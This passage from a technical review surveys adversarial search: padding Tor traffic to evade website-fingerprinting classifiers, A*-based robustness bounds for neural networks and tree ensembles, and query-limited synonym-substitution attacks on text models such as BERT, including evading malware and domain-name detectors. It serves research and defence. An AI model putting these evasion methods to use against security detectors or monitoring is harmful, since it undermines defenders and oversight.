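To limit the running time, Kulynych and colleagues ran the search only on traces with fewer than 2,000 packets that the classifier had put in the monitored set. These 577 traces averaged 1,750 packets. Hill climbing succeeded on all of them, taking 0.8 seconds on average. It added 12 packets on average, about 0.7 per cent of the average trace, and never more than 52. Each iteration adds one packet, so no search came near the limit of 5,000 iterations.

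Random search, which adds dummy packets in random places until the classifier's prediction changes, also succeeded almost every time and took only about 0.3 seconds, but it needed many more packets. The heuristic's 100 per cent success rate is therefore only a slight improvement, and its main benefit is that it adds far fewer packets.

Kulynych and colleagues also ran four existing defences on the same traces. The decoy-page defence loads a second page alongside the real one. BuFLO sends packets at a constant rate in both directions, and CS-BuFLO is a variant designed to have lower overhead. WTF-PAD fills long gaps between packets with fake bursts. These defences added as many as about 3,000 packets. BuFLO had the highest overhead, and the other three evaded the classifier in only 70 to 80 per cent of cases. CS-BuFLO and WTF-PAD often failed on traces shorter than 1,000 packets.

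The comparison shows how little padding it takes to fool this classifier, but the methods aren't compared on equal terms. The four defences use no information about the observer's classifier and are designed to hide patterns that any classifier might use, whereas hill climbing uses the classifier's output at every step. If it scores every distinct child, an average run needs about 21,000 classifier outputs. No censor would provide them, so the user would have to train a substitute model and hope the result also fools the real one. Kulynych and colleagues didn't test this, although they expected results similar to those for the bot detector.

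They call the hill-climbing result a tight upper bound on the minimal cost of a successful defence. It is an upper bound, since each padded trace fools the classifier. But they had no lower bound to compare it with, so we don't know whether it is tight, and the true minimum might be 11 packets or 3.

Using the method on live traffic is harder still. The search edits a finished trace, and the readings depend on its total length, but a user has to decide before the rest of the page has arrived whether to send a dummy packet. A cooperating computer at the other end also has to send any incoming dummies.

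### An observer who trains on the defended traffic

The most serious objection is that the classifier was not retrained on padded traces. Tor's code is public, so an observer can run any defence built into it, collect padded traces and train on them. Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mockingbird* that the observer therefore has the advantage of moving second, which in research on adversarial examples usually belongs to whoever crafts the examples.

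A standard gradient-based attack on image classifiers, adapted to traffic, reduced the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting from 98 to 3 per cent and that of a CUMUL classifier from 92 to 31 per cent. Deep Fingerprinting is a neural network that reads the sequence of packet directions. The adversarial traces were built against a third model, so they transferred to classifiers that the method had not used. But after Deep Fingerprinting was trained on such traces, its accuracy returned to 97 per cent.

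Hill climbing would probably do no better than the gradient-based method against a retrained classifier. It follows the classifier's score as closely as that method follows a gradient, so it is likely to put packets in similar places on every visit to a site, a pattern the classifier can learn.

Mockingbird, the defence that Rahman and colleagues developed in response, relies much less on the classifier. It draws random traces from other sites, picks the one nearest to the user's trace, and moves the user's trace towards it by lengthening bursts, which are runs of packets in one direction. If progress stalls, it draws new targets. It uses the classifier only as a goal test, to determine when to stop, and not as a heuristic. Rahman and colleagues tested the defence on 95 sites against two neural networks trained on defended traffic, and compared it with WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie, which makes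 pairs of sites look alike.

| Defence | Extra bandwidth | First guess correct | Correct site among first two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 86–90% | 92–95% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 72% | 40–44% | 94–97% |
| Mockingbird | 58% | 35–62% | 50–72% |

Without a defence, the two networks were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Mockingbird gives partial protection, and its relative overhead is more than eighty times that of the hill-climbing traces. The two experiments used different data and tasks, so this ratio only roughly indicates the overhead needed to withstand retraining. Repeated visits also weaken the protection. An observer who compared the ten most likely sites from each of five visits to the same site could identify the right one in 27 to 36 per cent of cases. Mockingbird still needs the whole burst sequence in advance, which Rahman and colleagues propose to take from a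 regularly updated database of earlier visits.

### Defences since Mockingbird

Many later defences address the practical problems. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a move towards methods that create changes in real time without access to the observer's model. They warn that most studies test defences against observers who trained before the defence existed, which can make the results too optimistic.

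Newer classifiers have also weakened the case for ignoring timing. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) tested eleven of them on traffic from 95 sites, protecting each trace with a randomly chosen defence: WTF-PAD, Walkie-Talkie or the padding defence FRONT. Classifiers that used only packet directions were 32 to 70 per cent accurate, but the best of the eleven reached 96 per cent. The dummy packets had disrupted the order of directions but left much of the timing information intact.

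Work from 2026 suggests that padding alone may not be enough, even when a search optimises its placement. Lantern's *Website fingerprinting*, a digest of research papers, summarises a study of "ephemeral" defences, which generate a new padding scheme for every connection. With unlimited training, a recent classifier called Laserbeak still identified 93.5 per cent of traces with this padding, compared with 96.5 per cent of undefended traces. Defences that also delayed packets reduced this to 71.8 per cent, but they slow down browsing. The VPN provider Mullvad has offered ephemeral defences for over a year.

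A defence that survives retraining may still be vulnerable to other adaptive attacks. Lantern describes an attack that trains a network on the relation between original and defended traces. The attack restored accuracy to more than 80 or 90 per cent against three defences that had held an ordinary retrained classifier to between 2 and 35 per cent. The same study proposes Chameleon, which makes each trace imitate one of several others at random and lets different pages share the same models, so that there is no fixed relation to learn. Four classifiers trained on twenty defended versions of every trace were right only 17 to 31 per cent of the time. On another dataset, Chameleon increased traffic by 131 per cent.

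Randomness helps only if the observer can't learn its overall pattern. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) tested a randomised defence for household devices, whose traffic can reveal what kind of device is sending it. On one dataset, training on defended traffic raised the observer's score from 0.80 to 0.93 out of 1. In a separate test, training on about a third of the available data gave the observer most of its improvement. Fresh random output from the same defence didn't restore the protection.

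These studies may also overstate what an observer can do in practice, since most public datasets come from automated visits. According to Lantern, classifiers that were up to 99 per cent accurate on scripted browsing were less than 10 per cent accurate on traffic from real people. Training on browsing simulated by language models raised the accuracy of two of them to 77 and 85 per cent.

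## A* for robustness bounds on neural networks and tree ensembles

A* can bound a model's robustness even when the search is too large to finish. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, the lowest estimated total cost among the nodes waiting to be expanded is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost. The cost of any adversarial example already found is an upper bound. The gradient-based heuristic that Kulynych and colleagues used for their nonlinear bot detector can overestimate, so it doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

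A Lipschitz constant avoids this problem. It is a number K such that moving any input by a distance d changes the classifier's output by at most K · d. In the earlier example, the score x² − 4 is −3 at x = 1, so it must rise by 3 to reach the boundary. If inputs must lie between 0 and 3, the slope never exceeds 6. Dividing 3 by 6 gives 0.5, a safe underestimate of the true distance, which is 1.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker et al., 2018) uses this idea to search for a neural network's maximum safe radius around an image, which is the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example. This radius is the minimal adversarial cost when the attacker's cost is distance.

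Let m(x) be the margin, the network's confidence in its current class minus its confidence in the runner-up. The class changes when the margin reaches zero. If K is the largest sum of the Lipschitz constants of the current class and any other class, the margin can't fall faster than K per unit of distance, so the boundary is at least

h(x) = m(x) / K

away. The distance heuristic for the linear bot detector has the same form, with the dual norm of the weights as the constant.

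### From a grid to all possible images

Pixel values are continuous, so Wu and colleagues search a grid where each step changes one pixel by a fixed amount τ. A closer adversarial example may lie between grid points, but any image is within half a cell diagonal of a grid point. With N pixel values and straight-line distance, half a diagonal is ½ · √N · τ. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, that is 14τ, so keeping the error to at most 0.1 would require about 140 steps between black and white.

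Wu and colleagues prove that the answer found on the grid is at most half a diagonal too high if m(x)/K is at least half a diagonal at every grid point x. Under this condition, every image within half a diagonal of a grid point has the same class as that point, so testing the grid points also determines the class of every image between them.

With straight-line distance, though, the condition fails whenever the grid contains an adversarial example. A path of single steps leads from the original image to that example, and somewhere on the path two neighbouring points have different classes. If each were at least half a diagonal from the boundary of its class, they would be at least a full diagonal apart, but they are only τ apart. So the condition can hold only in a region where all grid points have the same class. It then proves that the region contains no adversarial example, which gives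 a useful lower bound, but it can't show that an example the search has found is close to the minimum.

### Two players and two bounds

Wu and colleagues describe the search as a game. They divide the pixels into groups, called features, either by how strongly each pixel affects the network's output or with an image-processing method that ignores the network. The first player picks a feature and the second changes one pixel in it by τ. When the goal is to compute the maximum safe radius, both players try to reach the nearest adversarial example, so the game is an ordinary path search in which each change takes two decisions.

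A* provides the lower bound. Its priority is the distance from the original image plus h(x). This sum is a valid lower bound for L1 distance, where changes to different pixels add up, but not for straight-line distance. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is one step away in each of two pixels. It is √2 ≈ 1.41 steps from the original, but after the first change the priority can be as high as 1 + 1 = 2. A* may therefore return a more distant example first.

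Wu and colleagues instead take their lower bound from the depth of the tree. Once A* has explored every node up to a certain depth without finding an adversarial example, they report the distance for that depth. This assumes that all nodes at the same depth are equally far from the original, which is again false for straight-line distance, because two steps in one pixel lead farther than one step in each of two pixels. Using the shortest distance at each depth would keep the bound valid for the grid points.

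The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the search moves down the tree, favouring branches that have led to close adversarial examples or that it has rarely tried. It adds the children of the node it reaches, then makes random changes from each child until the class changes or the image leaves the permitted region. It uses the resulting distances to update the branches above. Every adversarial example it finds is real, so the distance to the closest one found so far is always an upper bound on the minimum distance.

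### The gap between the bounds

The experiments used networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). For one image of a 4, the upper bound fell to 2.84 after a few rounds, while the lower bound reached 0.012. The upper bound is equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white, and the lower bound to changing one pixel by three of its 255 grey levels. The true radius could be anywhere between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

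Wu and colleagues present these curves as converging, though both bounds improve only slowly. A round of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes, as did early A* rounds, but A* rounds could take hours once the tree had grown. In another test on the same image, with the number of rounds fixed, the gap between the bounds widened as the search could change more pixels. Wu and colleagues estimate that the full tree for such small images has roughly 1,000²⁰ nodes.

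The heuristic causes much of the problem. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so m(x)/K can't exceed 1/K, however far away the boundary is. K must also be at least as large as the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere, even if the output is nearly flat around the image being tested.

The game also has a competitive version, in which the first player picks features to keep the second from reaching an adversarial example. This version tests whether restricting the attacker to certain parts of an image would help prevent adversarial examples. It replaces A* with alpha-beta pruning, the standard method in chess programs for skipping moves that can't affect the result. For a photograph of a ship divided into ten features, the bounds after three rounds were 0.48 and 1.75, much closer together than for the digit.

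The search did well as an attack without guarantees. Wu and colleagues multiplied the heuristic by a constant, as weighted A* does, and counted how many pixels the search changed in the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. On MNIST, their tool changed 6.1 pixels on average in 4 seconds, while the best of five competitors changed 7.1 in 17 seconds. On CIFAR-10, another competitor, L0-TRE, did slightly better, changing 2.6 pixels in a quarter of a second, compared with 2.9 in five seconds for their tool. Changing about five of 37,632 input values, on average, was enough to make a network that had won a traffic-light recognition competition misclassify an image.

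Other verifiers available in 2018 worked from the network's internal structure. Some translated the whole network into constraints for an exact solver, and Wu and colleagues put the limit of one such method, Reluplex, at about 300 ReLU units. Others, such as CROWN, bounded the output layer by layer, which gives a lower bound on the radius but no way to refine it. Wu and colleagues' search improves both bounds when given more computing time. It needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant, but two of the methods they suggest for estimating the constant, FastLip and CROWN, require the network's parameters.

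### Choosing one leaf from each tree

The trees in a decision-tree ensemble compare features with fixed thresholds, so the ensemble's output is constant between thresholds. This leaves finitely many cases to check without imposing a grid. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) presents Veritas, a system that searches these cases with A*.

In each tree, an input passes through a series of comparisons and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds up these numbers and chooses the positive class if the total is above zero. The inputs that end at a given leaf form a box, such as "age below 12 and at least 20 reviews". Leaves of different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap. Veritas builds a path by choosing a leaf from the first tree, then a compatible leaf from the second, and so on. A complete path has one leaf from every tree, and every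 input in the overlap of their boxes gets the same score.

This search maximises the score, not the attacker's cost. Veritas applies the attacker's limit before the search by discarding all leaves that no input within a chosen distance δ of the original can reach. The distance is L∞, so each feature may change by less than δ.

Here g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. The heuristic h adds up the highest value among the compatible leaves in each remaining tree. In a maximisation problem, an admissible heuristic must never underestimate. This one never does, because the leaf that the path eventually uses in each tree is always among those considered. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) prove in an earlier version of the paper that it is also consistent. Adding a leaf never enlarges the overlap, so the maximum for each remaining tree never rises.

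For example, suppose an account is 10 days old and has 10 reviews, and a positive score means "honest". The ensemble has three trees:

| Tree | Leaf values |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3 if age < 12, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | 2 if age < 11, otherwise −1 |
| 3 | −1 if reviews < 12, otherwise 0.5 |

The account scores −3 + 2 − 1 = −2. If both features can change by less than 3, all six leaves are reachable, and the first estimate is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. This estimate is too high because it combines leaves that would require an account to be both over 12 and under 11 days old.

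| Round | Leaves chosen so far | g + h | New paths, with g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 | age ≥ 12 (0.5), age < 12 (−0.5) |
| 2 | age ≥ 12 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | add age ≥ 11 (0.5) |
| 3 | age ≥ 12, age ≥ 11 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | add reviews ≥ 12 (0.5), add reviews < 12 (−1) |
| 4 | age ≥ 12, age ≥ 11, reviews ≥ 12 | 0.5 | path complete |

The highest score is 0.5, so an account with an age of 12 and 12 reviews is an adversarial example at distance 2. If each feature must change by less than 2, the age and the number of reviews both stay below 12. The first estimate is then −3 + 2 − 1 = −2, which proves without further search that no adversarial example is closer than 2.

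### Bounds at any time

Veritas can stop early because the largest g + h among the waiting paths is an upper bound on the score. If this bound is below zero, no adversarial example exists within δ. A complete path with a positive score gives an adversarial example. An upper bound on the score can therefore give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a lower bound on the score can give an upper bound on that distance.

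Plain A* may be slow to complete its first path, because short paths have the most optimistic estimates. Veritas therefore also runs a search with the priority g + ε · h, where ε is below 1, and raises ε each time it completes a path. This is Anytime Repairing A* adapted to maximisation. Devos and colleagues state that the best possible score is at most the score found divided by ε. This bound fails for negative scores. With ε = 0.5, a score of −1 would give a maximum of −2, below the score already found. The error has little effect in practice, since they use this search mainly to find complete paths quickly and prefer the upper bounds from plain A*.

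Veritas finds the distance by binary search over δ, increasing it when no adversarial example is possible and decreasing it otherwise. Each step resembles a bounded-cost search with δ as the budget, but δ limits the change to each feature rather than the attacker's total cost. If a step runs out of time before the upper bound drops below zero, Veritas treats an adversarial example as possible. The final distance is then lower than it could be, but it is still a valid lower bound.

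### Veritas against an exact solver

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with two other methods. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the exact distance by writing the trees as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and passing them to a general solver. The second method, MERGE, was introduced by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. They represented compatible leaves as a graph and showed that verifying one tree takes linear time, although the problem is NP-complete for ensembles. MERGE combines groups of trees step by step, without a heuristic to guide it, and returns a lower bound on the distance.

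The times below are averages per input, and the percentages show how close each lower bound came to the exact distance.

| Dataset | MILP, seconds | MERGE, seconds | MERGE, bound | Veritas, seconds | Veritas, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 37.3 | 2.88 | 56.9% | 0.51 | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 0.25 | 86.8% | 6.47 | 90.8% |
| Higgs | 2,640 | 2.87 | 46.3% | 1.45 | 88.1% |
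| ijcnn1 | 9.31 | 2.82 | 90.0% | 0.33 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | 30.2 | 4.26 | 83.5% | 2.21 | 85.5% |
| Webspam | 36.2 | 1.17 | 68.5% | 1.34 | 94.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 91.7% | 1.60 | 95.1% |

Veritas was between 13 and 1,828 times faster than MILP on six datasets and slower on the seventh, for reasons Devos and colleagues couldn't explain. Part of the speedup comes from computing a lower bound, which is easier than computing the exact distance. Stopping the MILP solver early for an approximate answer would save little time, because its interim bounds stay loose until just before it finishes. Stopping it whenever they were within 20 per cent of each other would have saved 12 minutes out of 114 hours. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82 per cent of its answers were within 20 per cent of the exact distance.

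Veritas never used more than 150 MiB of memory, while MERGE often failed with 4 GiB. MERGE's run time was also harder to control. On ten forest-cover inputs, it averaged 0.43 seconds with one setting and 11 seconds with the next.

The distance δ makes these problems easier because it removes most leaves before the search begins. In the 2020 experiments, Veritas also searched for the highest score under random constraints, some of which left nearly all leaves reachable. Its upper and lower bounds were within 50 per cent of each other in over 95 per cent of cases on three datasets, but in only 69 per cent of cases on Higgs. Larger ensembles and deeper trees widened the gap between the bounds.

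### Repeated attacks and easier models

Measuring a whole model's robustness means solving thousands of similar problems. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial examples for the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. In two datasets where they counted, fewer than a tenth of the features were each changed in more than 5 per cent of the examples.

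Their method learns these features from the first few hundred inputs. For each later input it keeps all other features fixed, removes the branches this makes unreachable, and runs Veritas or MILP on the smaller trees. Any adversarial example it finds also fools the full ensemble. A failure is inconclusive, because an example might require changing one of the fixed features. This happened for 6.4 per cent of inputs on average. The "mixed" variant therefore repeats failed searches on the full ensemble.

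On a random forest trained on road-safety data, Veritas took 52 minutes to process 10,000 inputs. The reduced search was 36 times faster, and the mixed variant was 4.5 times faster. Across all the datasets, the mixed variant gave a smaller gain, and in a few cases none. It finds an adversarial example within δ whenever the full search would, but not necessarily the nearest one, since a nearer example may change a feature that the first search kept fixed. The mixed variant can therefore speed up a count of vulnerable inputs without changing the result, but it can overstate the distance to the nearest example.

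Veritas was also faster than MILP in that study, taking 6 seconds to 12 minutes for 10,000 inputs on boosted trees, while MILP took 8 minutes to 3.7 hours. The comparison isn't fair, because Veritas used a fixed δ while MILP searched for the smallest distance.

The original Veritas handles two classes at a time. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that naively reducing a problem with more than two classes to a series of "this class or another" problems can give wrong results, and it generalises the search to avoid this.

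Another approach is to train models that need no search. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces "large-spread" ensembles, in which the thresholds of different trees are so far apart that an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree. The effects of an attack on separate trees then don't interact, and verification takes time proportional to N + m log m, for m trees with N nodes in total. That paper covers trees that vote, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to ensembles that add up scores. As with the linear bot detector, A* adds little once the parts of a score are independent. However, this approach restricts which trees the defender may train.

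Model size remains the main obstacle to verifying ordinary ensembles. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification with a MILP method took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Verifying random forests took about ten times as long as verifying boosted trees. Checks for related questions can be much faster. *CERBO* (2026) deals with recourse, where a person seeks a manageable change that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Its certifier took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person on boosted ensembles of up to 1,000 trees.

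### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority class of the k training examples closest to it. With k = 1, the space divides into Voronoi cells, each containing the inputs closest to one training example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) explains that the size of the smallest adversarial change is then the distance from the input to the nearest cell of another class, and that checking every such cell will find it.

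For larger k, each cell belongs to a set of k training examples, and *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) shows that the class is constant within each cell. Checking every cell soon becomes impractical, since with 1,000 training examples and k = 3 there are about 166 million possible sets. Sitawarin and colleagues instead search outwards from the input through neighbouring cells until they reach one with a different class.

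This is close to uniform-cost search. The nodes are cells, edges connect neighbouring cells, and the priority is the distance from the original input to the cell, which is measured directly and so doesn't depend on the path. The first cell of another class to leave OPEN must be the nearest, for much the same reason as in the proof for A*. A straight line from the input to the nearest point of the target cell passes only through cells that are at least as close to the input as the target is, so one of them is always in OPEN until the search reaches the target.

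### What limits each search

The number of features matters most for the neural-network search, since the grid grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In Veritas, a feature that no tree uses does not enlarge the search, but the number of leaf combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees, up to L^M for M trees with L leaves each. The size of the outward search through Voronoi cells depends on how many cells lie closer than the nearest adversarial example, and that number rises quickly with k.

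The heuristics also differ. Wu and colleagues use one constant for the steepest slope anywhere, so their estimate hardly reflects what the network does near a particular image. Veritas updates its estimate with every leaf it adds. The estimate leaves out only conflicts among the remaining trees, which is why the first estimate in the example was 3.5 instead of 0.5. The outward search has no estimate of the remaining distance, so it must work through every closer cell first.

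Any of these searches can run out of memory, because best-first search stores every node it has yet to expand. Veritas stayed within 150 MiB partly because its runs were short. Its main advantage over other tree verifiers is that it still returns a valid bound when stopped early. VoTE, from *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), lists every feasible combination of leaves, which works only when there are few of them. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, track whole boxes of inputs through the trees. Devos and colleagues left both tools out of their comparison because they check a fixed small distance and don't estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. MILP is still a good choice for a defender who needs that distance exactly and can wait for it.

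## Best-first search under a limit on model queries

Potential Search limits the cost of changing the input, but the attacker may also need to limit queries to the classifier. Queries take time and sometimes cost money, and *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang et al., 2023) points out that a monitoring system can easily notice large numbers of them.

A search may take fewer rounds without making fewer queries. On the marketplace filter, A* took one round fewer than uniform-cost search, but both submitted the same four accounts, because A* has to test every account it generates. When the heuristic needs the classifier, the query count depends on how many nodes the search generates, and expanding one text can generate hundreds.

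Most research on text attacks focuses on queries. Attackers can replace as many words as they like, so the only reason to replace few is to keep the meaning intact.

### Synonym substitution as a graph

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, search a graph in which each node is a text and each edge replaces one word with a synonym. Once replaced, a word cannot be replaced again, so no path returns to an earlier text. At most a tenth of the words may differ from the original.

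Whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence. For example, "similar" can't replace "like" where "like" is a verb. Ivgi and Berant remove replacements that change the part of speech or that, according to a sentence-comparison model, change the meaning too much. They also remove replacements that raise the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, by more than 25 per cent.

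Long texts still leave an enormous number of candidates to search. The IMDB film reviews average 242 words, of which 97 have synonyms, usually three or four each. That gives about 2 × 10⁶⁴ possible texts per review.

An ordinary greedy search queries the model on every child of the current text and moves to the best one. For an average review, that takes about 97 × 3.6 ≈ 350 queries per step. With 2,000 queries, the attacker can replace only five or six words, although the rules allow 25.

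Ivgi and Berant split each step in two, choosing first a position and then a synonym for it. To rate the positions, the search puts one randomly chosen synonym in each and queries the model on each result. It then queries the synonyms for only the most promising position. This takes about 97 + 3.6 ≈ 101 queries per step, so 2,000 queries allow roughly twenty steps.

The drawback of this saving is that the random synonym may have little effect at a position where another synonym would have worked. The search can recover from this mistake only if it can return to positions it has passed over.

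### Keeping earlier candidates

Greedy search, like hill climbing on padded traces, can't return to a candidate it has discarded. In Ivgi and Berant's example, the best choice for the first replacement leaves the model's confidence in the correct class at 0.60, and the second best leaves it at 0.65. Greedy search keeps only the text at 0.60, so it misses both adversarial examples, which have confidences of 0.45 and 0.40 and can be reached only from the text at 0.65.

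BFF (best-first search over a factorized graph) keeps all the candidates in a queue and always expands the one with the lowest confidence in the correct class. Suppose the queue holds two texts, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.65. BFF expands the first, and if all of its continuations score above 0.65, it expands the second next. This is best-first search with candidates ranked only by the confidence-based heuristic from the website-fingerprinting attack. Keeping the queue uses memory but no extra queries, because the attacker has already queried the model to score every candidate in it.

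The limit on replaced words makes this a bounded-cost problem in which every edge costs 1, but the priority doesn't account for how much of that bound remains. Suppose one text has used 24 of its 25 replacements and has a score of 0.60, while another has used 5 and has a score of 0.62. BFF expands the first, which has only one replacement left. If h is the score's excess over a threshold of 0.5, Potential Search would divide h by the number of replacements left, giving 0.10/1 = 0.10 for the first text and 0.12/20 = 0.006 for the second, and would expand the second. Ivgi and Berant didn't test such a priority, so it's an open question whether it would reduce the number of queries on text.

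### Results at 2,000 queries

Ivgi and Berant attacked a film review classifier and a model that answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (the BoolQ dataset). Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries per text. The table gives the percentage of texts that the models still got right, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Task | No attack | Random sampling | TextFooler | Genetic algorithm | BFF |
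|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 84.5 | 62.1 | 67.7 | 52.0 | 50.2 |

TextFooler, a widely used greedy attack, ranks the words once and then replaces them in that order. BFF fooled the review classifier on about 47 per cent of the reviews it had classified correctly, compared with 25 per cent for TextFooler and 22 per cent for random sampling. On the questions, TextFooler did worse than random sampling. The genetic algorithm, which makes new texts from the best ones found so far, came close to BFF. Ivgi and Berant had modified it to store earlier results so that it never queried the model twice for the same text.

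With few queries, TextFooler and random sampling found more adversarial examples than BFF, but they then levelled off, and BFF took the lead after a few hundred queries. Removing the queue lowered BFF's success, especially on the questions. Greedy search without the split steps did badly because each step used so many of the allowed queries. Expanding two texts at a time instead of one also lowered success at up to 2,000 queries, though Ivgi and Berant think it could help with more queries.

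No single attack found all the adversarial examples. BFF alone left 49.9 per cent of the reviews correctly classified, but BFF and TextFooler together left 41.2 per cent, which suggests that TextFooler succeeded on about a sixth of the reviews where BFF had failed. Any such percentage is only an upper bound on robustness, and BFF and the genetic algorithm kept finding more adversarial examples with larger budgets.

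The strict rules for synonyms also matter. Under TextFooler's looser rules, with no limit on replacements or queries, both attacks succeeded almost every time. But those rules allowed "unconvincing" to replace "compelling" in a film review, which reverses the verdict. To check their own rules, Ivgi and Berant had graduate students label the texts. The students correctly labelled 98 per cent of the original reviews and 96 per cent of those BFF had changed. For the questions, the figures were 89 and 83.5 per cent, so some of the attacks probably changed the right answer or made it hard to find.

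### Training on the examples found

A defender can add adversarial examples to the training data. Defenders usually attacked a finished model once and then retrained it on the resulting examples. Ivgi and Berant also ran the attack at every training step, so that the examples were always generated against the current model. The table shows the percentage of texts on which both BFF and TextFooler failed, and how many times longer training took.

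| Training | Reviews, survived | Reviews, time | Questions, survived | Questions, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 | ×1 | 50.0 | ×1 |
| 12 random variants of each text | 60.1 | ×12 | 63.0 | ×13 |
| BFF, once | 54.3 | ×60 | 62.3 | ×63 |
| TextFooler, every step | 67.4 | ×58 | 65.3 | ×28 |
| Random search, every step | 68.5 | ×249 | 66.0 | ×280 |
| BFF, every step | 78.9 | ×271 | 68.7 | ×216 |

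Running BFF at every training step gave the most robust models, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. These models also resisted the genetic algorithm better, with the share of reviews surviving its attack rising from 54.1 to 81.9 per cent. But this training takes hundreds of times longer, and a defender without the time for it is better off not using search. Training on twelve random variants of each text, generated without queries, gave better results than training on examples from a one-off BFF attack and took about a fifth of the time.

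### A toolkit for many kinds of input

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a general toolkit that treats evasion as graph exploration for tables, text and program files. Users define the edges by choosing transformations, such as changing a category or inserting a character. They can also add constraints, so that if one feature is the sum of two others, for example, it is recalculated after every change. The bot-detector experiment had no such rule for its count of apps.

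The user then chooses how to score an input, how to rank the edges leading from it, and how to search. The usual score is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier becomes less sure of its original answer. Edges can be ranked in four ways:

- at random;
- by testing every edge, which takes a query for each;
- from a table of the average effect that each transformation had on a set of training inputs;
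- with a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict which edges will help.

The table and the learned model rank edges without querying the classifier about each one. The search is either beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best inputs at each step, or simulated annealing, which tries random sequences of changes and accepts bad ones less often as time runs out. Eykholt and colleagues considered A* too restrictive for a general tool, because some users would prefer a fast search that sometimes fails. The built-in searches limit the number of changes but don't otherwise penalize them, although users can supply a score that does.

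One experiment tested an attack on five classifiers of mortgage applications. The attack could change up to two of seven categorical features, or up to three when it used simulated annealing. The figures are success rates on 2,000 applications, half approved and half rejected.

| Classifier | Random | Every edge tested | Table | Learned model | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 38% | 92% | 89% | 81% | 97% |
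| Gradient-boosted trees | 14% | 58% | 26% | 52% | 57% |
| Logistic regression | 34% | 100% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| Random forest | 27% | 100% | 70% | 86% | 75% |
| Neural network | 36% | 100% | 94% | 71% | 97% |

The learned model saved time only when queries were slow. Against the random forest, it took 0.04 seconds per application, compared with 1.46 for testing every edge. Against the decision tree, where queries are almost instant, it took 0.018 seconds, compared with 0.010 for testing every edge. The table took only 0.002 seconds against the decision tree and succeeded nearly as often as testing every edge.

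These success rates are weak evidence about real applicants, because the seven features include age, race and gender, and half of the attacks turned an approval into a rejection. The graph is also tiny, since each application has 22 neighbours and only 207 different applications lie within two changes. A defender could query all 207 and prove whether an application was safe from attacks of up to two changes, whereas a beam search that keeps five candidates may miss a successful pair of changes.

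Some malware contacts its operators through domain names that a program generates, and a classifier tries to recognise these names. With up to three inserted, deleted or substituted characters, beam search that tested every edge succeeded on 85 per cent of names, compared with 70 per cent using the learned model and 45 per cent using the table. The learned model was no faster here than testing every edge, and it used about twice as many changes on average (2.56 compared with 1.24).

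Eykholt and colleagues also used a gradient attack to pick a target in the classifier's numeric features, then searched for a name close to it. The success rate fell from 85 to 56 per cent and the time per name rose from 0.4 to 23 seconds, probably because no real name has some of the target values. Training on such targets also worked less well than training on real names found by the search. The targets raised accuracy on adversarial names from 19 to 29 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary names from 92 to 82 per cent. Real names raised accuracy on adversarial names to 45 per cent and left accuracy on ordinary names at 92 per cent.

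In the last experiment, the search altered 38 of 93 malware files so that a publicly available detector missed them. Eykholt and colleagues then uploaded these files to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate was 58 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the original files. The search had not queried any of those products. As with the bot detector, attacking a substitute model is less certain to succeed, but it makes the limit on queries to the real target almost irrelevant.

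### When a wider search repays its queries

Comparisons between text attacks are often unfair, because a new attack usually comes with new rules about which replacements are valid. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) kept the rules fixed and changed only the search. The table gives its results against BERT, a widely used language model, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

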